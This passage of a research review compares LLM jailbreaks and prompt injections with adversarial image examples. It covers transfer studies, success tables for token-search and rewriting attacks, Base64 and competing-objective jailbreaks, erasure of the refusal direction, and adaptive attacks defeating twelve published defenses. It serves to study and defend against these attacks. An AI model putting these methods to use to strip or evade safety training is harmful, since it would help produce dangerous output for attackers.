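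Qi and colleagues avoided concluding that text attacks are inherently weaker, because better search methods might narrow the gap. GCG appeared shortly after the first version of their paper, so we can learn little from their comparison about the best text attack, even that of 2023.

### When image jailbreaks transfer

Image attacks on classifiers often transfer between models, and there was some early evidence that image jailbreaks do too. Qi and colleagues measured how often three models produced toxic continuations of 1,225 difficult text prompts. Images optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which, like MiniGPT-4, is built around Vicuna, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on a version of LLaVA that uses Llama 2. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the strongest of several images.

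Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues then tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They counted an attack as successful only if Claude 3 Opus judged the reply both harmful and useful to an attacker. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The image had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

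Pictures built to attack eight models at once broke all eight, with about the same effort as breaking one, but still failed on every model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues also took models with identical starting weights and varied only the training data. A picture that scored about 87.5% on the attacked model scored 40–60% on the variants, against roughly 15% without an attack. When they attacked one model and then continued to train it, the picture gradually lost most of its effect. They got near the maximum score on a target model only by attacking eight closely related models, and even this failed when the target had gone through an extra stage of training.

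This result fits the analogy poorly. Image jailbreaks are the closest match to classic adversarial examples in how attackers make them, but they mostly don't transfer between models, and transfer is one of the best-known properties of classic examples. Text jailbreaks, which match less well, transfer at least some of the time.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that what matters is the place where the attack enters the model. Networks trained on similar data tend to compute similar outputs from the same inputs, but they can represent those inputs internally in different ways. Suppose a network first turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$ and then applies weights $w$ to it. A second network computes the same function with a rotated representation:

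$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the rotation. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks, because they give the same output for every input. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the internal representation, the output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first network and by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$ in the second.

In two dimensions, let $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$. The first network's output changes by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta = (0, 1)$ and the second network's output doesn't change. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the transferred effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times that of the original. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the opposite sign.

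The experiments mostly fit this account. Pixel perturbations transferred between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not. The language model experiments used 80 optimized input vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. These usually failed on independently developed models, but they transferred among models fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 model, and the internal representations of those fine-tuned models had stayed very similar.

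On this view, a picture shown to a vision-language model acts like a change to the model's internal representation, because each model's connecting layer converts pictures into vectors in its own way. To test this, Gupta and colleagues built GCG suffixes on pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The suffixes could transfer to other models in the collection, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues also optimized vectors placed after the connecting layer, and these transferred too. A user who can only upload pictures could not carry out the second attack, but its success supports the idea that the connecting layer is responsible.

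The theory is better at explaining why attacks on representations usually fail to transfer than at explaining when text attacks will succeed. The proof assumes that two networks compute exactly the same function, but chatbots with different safety training do not. Text attacks can therefore fail to transfer too, as suffixes did with Llama 2 and Gemma. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, that their results with optimized vectors were unstable, and that they tested only models with a separate connecting layer for images.

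Image jailbreaks found with the standard search method rarely transfer to other models, and the method itself may also be part of the reason. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to a loss function that made images overfit the model they were optimized on.

### Token search against later models

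Automated token search has a mixed record in later results. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One of the attacks was LLM-Adaptive, which combines a written prompt with a search over tokens. It belongs to the same class as GCG, which they did not run. The table compares LLM-Adaptive with ReNeLLM, in which a second language model rewrites a request and disguises it as part of another task.

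| Model | Public weights | LLM-Adaptive | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 97% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 99% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | No | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | No | 0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 5% | 79.5% |

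Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to better safety training, including training that teaches a model to reason about its rules before it answers. This may well be part of the explanation, but differences in the attacker's access fit the results in the table at least as well as progress over time does. LLM-Adaptive broke every model with public weights at least 91% of the time, including Qwen3 235B from 2025. It failed only on closed models, where an attacker cannot compute gradients and may also face the company's filters. Separating these causes would require an experiment that gave the attacker the same access to every model.

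The ReNeLLM column also shows that a model can resist token search and still be vulnerable to other attacks. LLM-Adaptive almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini, but ReNeLLM's disguised requests succeeded most of the time. Qwen2.5-Max resisted both attacks in the table, but ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded against it 73% of the time.

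Token search is also slow and uses many tokens. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes on average, compared with 5,700 tokens and 48 seconds for ReNeLLM. LLM-Adaptive's prompts did have the highest average transfer rate of the 13 attacks, at 43%, but Xu and colleagues measured transfer only on three open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Developers have since released far more capable systems than any of the ten in the table, so these rates describe how well models resisted token search in 2025 and earlier.

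## Studies of why the two kinds of attack work

The two kinds of attack may exploit different weaknesses, even though attackers can find some jailbreaks with search methods adapted from image research. Researchers have compared the causes by studying what training teaches each kind of model and what happens inside a chatbot when an attack succeeds.

### Small changes that add up

In the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, many tiny shifts add up to a large change in a weighted sum of the inputs. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by

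$$\epsilon m n = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7.$$

If the model converts this total into a probability with the logistic formula, a shift of 4.7 can raise its confidence that the picture shows a cat from 12% to 94%. Random noise of the same size would barely change the total, because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If the weights were all the same size, the noise would typically shift the total by about 0.012. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail under attack.

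Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range. Neural networks are not linear overall, but the researchers argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that their one-step attack, which is exact only for a linear model, also made a neural network misread 89.4% of digits.

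A later test contradicts the strict version of this account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the boundaries. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the account's basic assumption is false. That may be slightly too strong, since the network's output can still climb fairly steadily across many linear regions, in which case small effects would still add up. Even then, the account would only explain how a tiny change can have a large effect, not why training produces a network that responds to such changes.

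### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the network responds to them because they carry real information about the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

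$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust. A faint pattern common in cat pictures may be useful but not robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears over faint patterns.

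To test this, they built a training set that looks completely mislabeled:

1. Take a picture from CIFAR-10, for example of a dog.
2. Change it very slightly, until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Add it to the new training set with the label "cat", although anyone can see that it shows a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

If the changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats and done no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Instead, it labeled 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, all pictures in a class received the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like to people would then mislabel real dogs,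 but accuracy was still 43.7%.

This is good causal evidence, because Ilyas and colleagues controlled which features a network could learn from the training set. In the version with random labels, a little visible information about the correct class may have leaked through, but in the harder version any such leak would have lowered the score. They also built an opposite dataset that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had good accuracy under attack, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

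The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns fools both. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabeled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Adversarial examples can have causes other than faint but useful patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Image attacks therefore have at least two causes, which complicates the question of whether jailbreaks have the same cause.

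### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work is a pair of failures that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would violate the first two goals. For example, the attacker can ask the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and once it has written the phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

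The other failure is mismatched generalization. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, then goes through safety training on a much smaller and less varied set of examples. It may therefore have abilities that safety training did not cover. For example, large models can read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form.

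Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests taken or adapted from the companies' safety testing, and labeled the replies by hand. For several attacks, they also tested a version that removed or reversed the feature thought to make the attack work. The table shows the share of the 32 requests for which each method obtained an on-topic answer.

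| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |

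The controls support the explanation, since a long instruction about wording had little effect unless it made refusal harder. But each request accounts for about three percentage points, so the gap between 22% and 6% is the difference between seven requests and two, and the agreeable phrase had no effect on Claude. The reversed rules are a more convincing control because they failed on both models. Encoding the reply in Base64 as well as the request made the attack much stronger, which suggests that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written.

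To check that they hadn't tailored the attacks to 32 requests, they ran the best three against GPT-4 and Claude on 317 new ones, which they did not look at until they had collected the replies. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused Base64 requests, but it gave a harmful answer only 3% of the time. In 91% of cases the outcome was unclear, mostly because the model could not follow the encoded text. GPT-4 could follow it, so the more capable model was more exposed to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger won't fix mismatched generalization and may add new gaps.

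A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude, but Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Its training had apparently left another kind of gap, since Claude had learned to reject the role-play format but not to judge the request inside it, and other formats still worked.

These experiments show that particular wording causes a model to comply, but not that the training process is responsible. Wei and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4 with more encoded examples to see whether the attack stopped working, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

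This account broadly resembles that of Ilyas and colleagues. In both, training rewards something slightly different from what people want, and the model does well by that standard. The details differ a good deal. A picture altered by 8/255 is very close to the pictures a classifier trained on, while a Base64 request is very far from anything in safety training. And anyone who reads a prompt that exploits competing objectives can see how it puts pressure on the model.

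Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested the generalization account on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety before answering. They combined a request for contrasting good and bad examples, an expert role and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The reported success rate rose from 14.3% with the contrast request alone to 71.4% with all three. They conclude that the model had learned to resist each technique separately but not in combination.

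That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The study used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the percentages correspond to one and five of those categories. It reports no results for the expert role or the self-rating alone, so we can't tell whether the model resisted each of them separately. The contrast plus the self-rating also reached five categories, so the expert role added nothing measurable. Shida and colleagues attribute the effect to "cognitive overload", which they did not measure. The safest reading is that combinations beat at least one simple attack on a newer model, as they had on GPT-4 and Claude.

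### The refusal direction

With open models, researchers can look for causes inside the network. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the points $h$ for each group, and subtracted:

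$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless}).$$

This gives a candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. They then intervened in two ways. Writing $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, they either erased that direction from every point or added it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad\qquad h' = h + r.$$

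Erasing the refusal direction nearly eliminated refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction causes refusal, because changing a direction that was only correlated with refusal would not turn refusal off and on.

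The erasure can also be made permanent by editing a model's weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% and the original 79.9%. A model can evidently lose its tendency to refuse while keeping its knowledge, as one would expect if a hidden classifier determines whether the model refuses and the rest of the model produces the answer. The separation isn't perfect. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its standard safety instructions, but to only 22.6% with them.

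The researchers also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, because they found it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts such a direction from newer models, including Qwen3-8B, by comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered.

The researchers ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests, each alone, with an optimized suffix that defeats refusal, and with random suffixes of the same length. The signal along the refusal direction was strong for the requests alone and stayed strong with random suffixes, but it fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimized suffix.

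They traced this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally take information from the words of the request. When the suffix was present, they took it mostly from the suffix instead and contributed less to the signal.

The random suffixes are a good control, so it is reasonable to conclude that this suffix causes the signal to fall. It is less certain that the fall is the whole reason the attack works. One way to check would be to restore the signal with the suffix still in place and see whether the model refuses again. The analysis also covers only one suffix and one small model, as the paper says.

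### Whether different attacks look alike inside the model

If optimized suffixes and readable jailbreaks had the same effect inside a model, that would be some reason to treat them as one phenomenon. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked at this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to distinguish features linked to harmful content from features linked to refusal.

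They first showed that the harm features help activate the refusal features. Forcing the harm features down reduced refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while doing the same to random features reduced them by 5% and 19%. They then measured the effects of two sets of attacks. One set consisted of harmful requests rewritten to look innocent, each compared with a version that made the harm explicit again. The other consisted of unchanged requests with suffixes added.

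| Change in activity | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful disguise | −73% | −40% |
| Refusal features, failed disguise | −18% | −10% |
| Harm features, successful disguise | −49% | −10% |
| Harm features, failed disguise | −30% | −5% |
| Refusal features, added suffix | −72% | −35% |

Disguises and suffixes reduced the refusal features by similar amounts. In Llama, a successful disguise left the harm features almost unchanged, so the model seems to have detected the harmful content without refusing. In Gemma, the disguise weakened both sets of features, so the same attack can make two models fail at different points.

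Yeo and colleagues found, however, that GCG did not work on either model, so they used suffixes built around framing words such as "fictional" instead of gibberish. The similarity is therefore between two kinds of readable attack. The harm-feature experiment is causal, because they changed the features directly, but the figures in the table measure what accompanies a successful jailbreak.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, did include GCG, and compared it with PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts by repeated variation and selection. They reduced the model's internal representation of each prompt to two dimensions, chosen so that 100 harmful and 100 harmless reference prompts lay far apart, and measured how far the attacks moved prompts toward the harmless group. On Llama 2 7B, unmodified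 harmful requests were at a distance of 85.0 from the center of that group.

| Distance from harmless prompts | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | 72.6 | 74.9 | 37.5 |
| Successful attacks | 45.5 | 46.1 | 28.9 |

For all three attacks, successful prompts ended up closer to the harmless ones than failed prompts did. The same was true on two other Llama models, but not for PAIR on Gemma 7B, which separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly to begin with. Lin and colleagues then changed GCG's objective to push prompts toward the harmless ones, and its success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%. That makes the pattern more than a correlation, although a new prompt changes many things inside a model besides the prompt's position on one axis.

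However, a prompt can look harmless to the model and still fail as an attack. PAIR's failed prompts were closer to the harmless group than GCG's successful ones. A likely reason is that PAIR sometimes rewrites a request until little of the harm is left. The model then answers a different question from the one the attacker wanted answered, and Lin and colleagues count unrelated replies as failures. GCG leaves the request in place, so it can succeed with a smaller shift toward the harmless group.

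*Between the Bars* studies gradient-based jailbreaks such as GCG suffixes and compares them with prompts of very similar meaning. It reports that the jailbreaks are highly unusual text for the model but change its internal activity in an organized way. Using what they learned about that change, the researchers could make models more or less susceptible to jailbreaks and get harmful text without any jailbreak. The paper describes the attacks as "bugs" that induce "features". If this is right, an input that looks like nonsense can still trigger something general in the model.

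*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) studies jailbreaks of the kind people share online. Its prompts rely mostly on role-play, personas and instructions to ignore the rules, and it excludes GCG and PAIR. In eight models, a simple classifier could tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using the models' internal representations, often from the early layers onward. Kadali and Papalexakis state that this does not show that those layers cause the jailbreak.

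Another reason for caution is that four of their eight models had received no instruction or safety training. These models had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, yet the classifier still worked on them. It may have been detecting the style of role-play prompts more than anything specific to defeating safety training. They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest traces, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks. But they counted incoherent output as a stopped jailbreak, and the model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms already removed. The result shows that skipping layers can disrupt a harmful reply, but it reveals little about how the prompts get past refusal in an intact model.

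The studies give fair evidence that quite different attacks weaken the same refusal signal. This is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it may seem, because if the signal controls refusal, almost any attack that prevents refusal has to weaken it or block its effect. Similarly, every successful attack on an image classifier lowers the score of the correct label relative to some other label. Differences in cause would show up earlier, in how the signal came to be weak, and the evidence about that stage is thin. None of these studies compares a gibberish suffix with a human-written role-play prompt at that stage in the same model.

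### Attacks on circuitry and failures of generalization

In a short post, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau proposes sorting attacks by cause. A "cognition attack" exploits a particular model's circuitry with an input that recombines normally useful parts of the network in a harmful way. His examples include GCG suffixes and Base64. A "generalization attack" exploits the fact that training never settled how the model should behave in some situation, such as when a user claims that someone will kill them unless they build a bomb. He notes that neither "adversarial attack" nor "jailbreak" corresponds to one of these categories.

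The proposal resembles the distinction in image research between blind spots specific to one set of weights and patterns that training rewards. The best evidence for it comes from the attention heads in Qwen 1.8B. A suffix that draws those heads away from the request seems to exploit specific circuitry, while a story about a death threat doesn't obviously need to.

Other evidence fits the split less well. Pfau classifies Base64 as a cognition attack, but Wei and colleagues use it as their leading example of mismatched generalization, and the results from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 favor Wei and colleagues' reading. The attack became possible when a model learned to read the encoding, which suggests that safety training didn't yet cover that ability. GCG suffixes are also hard to classify. *Between the Bars* finds that they are far from normal text, so one could equally call their success a failure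 to generalize. Some also transfer between models, which a quirk of a single network would not explain.

Pfau's categories lead him to expect that resistance to generalization attacks will improve steadily with more ordinary training data, but he is less sure about cognition attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed roughly the reverse in tests by Xu and colleagues, resisting token search but not disguised requests. The attacker's limited access to the model may explain part of this result.

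## Defenses retested against attackers who adapt

For years, image researchers proposed defenses that looked strong in their own papers but failed when someone else attacked them. If jailbreaks are adversarial examples in any useful sense, defenses for language models should have a similar history. This prediction is easier to check than a claim about definitions or causes, because other researchers have retested a fair number of defenses for both image and language models.

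Most of the failures involve adaptive attacks, which attackers design to beat a defense they know about. Static attacks instead reuse inputs that worked on an earlier target.

### Thirty-two image defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered images so that a system can reject them. The methods came from the first seven papers on the subject. Against attacks designed to evade them, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

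One of the ten used a second network as a detector, and it caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Write $Z_i(x)$ for the classifier's score for label $i$ and $D(x)$ for the detector's score, which is positive if the image looks altered. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one classifier with an extra label, "altered", whose score is

$$G_{\text{altered}}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x).$$

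Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, "altered" gets 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers the detector's score to −0.5, "altered" gets only 4 and the ordinary label wins. A standard attack on the combined classifier therefore fools both networks at once. It succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. The detector had learned features of existing attacks that generalized poorly to other adversarial examples.

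Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. Their designers claimed, without proof, that all nine resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding the model's errors but didn't remove those errors. Some passed the image through a step that has no usable gradient. Others changed the image at random, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time.

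Both tricks have fairly simple answers. If a processing step $g$ returns roughly the image it receives, the attacker can run the whole defense but ignore $g$ when computing the gradient. If the defense applies a random change $t$, the attacker can average over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

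Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked, which used a variety of strategies. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. No single attack strategy worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

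Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defenses failed at least in part. Cherry-picking probably doesn't explain this, because the first two studies covered nearly every defense that met simple criteria, and the third reported every defense it had selected.

### Two forecasts from 2023

Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models might repeat this pattern. They noted that developers almost never use the best image defenses, because these are slow, reduce accuracy on ordinary images and protect only against narrowly defined attacks. Claude's chat interface seemed to filter prompts before the model saw them, but they expected such filters to fail as image detectors had. They acknowledged that newer models had been harder to break, which was some evidence against their forecast.

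Jain and colleagues got more hopeful results the same year. They tried a filter that rejects prompts containing a stretch of unusual text, and it caught every GCG suffix. They then adapted the attack by giving it a second goal, fluency, with weight $\alpha$:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{fluency}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest weight at which the attack still had any effect, only 20% of its prompts passed the filter. An attack on an image classifier would normally fool the model and pass a filter easily.

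Paraphrasing the prompt before the model sees it also worked well at first, cutting GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. But with white-box access to the paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. The filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts, and paraphrasing made the models' ordinary answers noticeably worse.

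Jain and colleagues could not tell whether the defenses were strong or the attacks were weak. GCG needs roughly 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack, so a modest defense can defeat it. Later perplexity experiments by Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the attacks were weak. When they limited how unusual the prompts could be, the success rate of a different search method fell by only seven percentage points.

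### Twelve defenses for language models

The largest retest so far appeared in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of their attacks repeats a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best and updates its approach. They used four families of attack:

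- **Gradients.** This was GCG, which they used against only one defense because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training proposes a prompt, sees the reply and its score, and tries again for five rounds. Training on many such sessions then makes high-scoring proposals more likely.
- **Search.** One language model rewrites the most promising prompts so far and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries to the target.
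- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded. The figures for the four detectors and the two defenses that change the prompt's layout come from search-based attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | How it works | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% (gradients), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
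| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Prompt injection | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 94% |
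| Protect AI | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret task | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

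Only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defenses against jailbreaks, although the paper's title mentions both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Both failed almost completely, but two defenses are a small sample. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which the attacker does not control the user's request, so the other ten results are better evidence about how researchers test defenses than about jailbreaks.

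Success rates also depended on the model being protected. With no defense, search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Except for PIGuard, no defense lowered Gemini's rate by that much. With defenses, the rate for GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%. The lowest rate was for Spotlighting, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that defenses of this type add no robustness, though results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

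PIGuard did relatively well against attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of legitimate tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks a lot of ordinary work will also block some attacks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would remain at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defenses, in which the system plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. These defenses suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the twelve failures don't cover every kind of protection. The same approach doesn't work against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, because the system can't plan without reading the user's request.

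### People against automated search

The competition covered only prompt injection. The paper is inconsistent about how many defenses people tested. One table lists eight, but the description of the competition mentions five. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the people because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred participants against a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% worked in any of the published comparisons.

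Participants also weren't told that a defense might be present, so they were not adaptive attackers in the strict sense, though they could watch the system respond and adjust. In several comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A detector is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practiced.

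Even so, the result is the opposite of what happened with images, where algorithms that needed little compute found adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could.

### The same problem, or a different one

Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of "the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. That description seems to conflict with their conclusion that testing defenses for language models has more in common with computer security than with the literature on adversarial examples, which had strong optimization attacks and clear definitions.

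They are compatible if the first is about what a defender has to show. Claiming that a system is secure means claiming that it withstands every permitted attack, so a single successful attack refutes the claim. Tests against old attacks provide very little evidence for such a claim, whether the input is a picture or a prompt. On this point, the earlier results with images were a good guide to the later results with prompts.

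But that successful prediction is weak evidence that jailbreaks and adversarial images have anything deeper in common. Someone who knew ordinary security practice but nothing about adversarial images could have guessed that defenses tested only on old attacks would fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues themselves trace the assumption that an attacker knows the system's design to an 1883 work on military cryptography.

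Like chatbot testers, image researchers had to think hard about how to attack each defense, as Tramèr and colleagues stress, but their main task was choosing a good loss function. They could then use gradient descent to find the attack. For a chatbot, a person may have to write the attack, so a failed attempt may only mean that someone else would have thought of a better one.

### Random smoothing

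Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts the idea to chatbots by randomly changing some characters in several copies of a prompt and combining the results. It relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or changing a patch of the same size, reduced the suffixes' success rate to below 1%.

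To see what combining the copies does, suppose each of ten altered copies gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, independently, and the system answers only if at least six do. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

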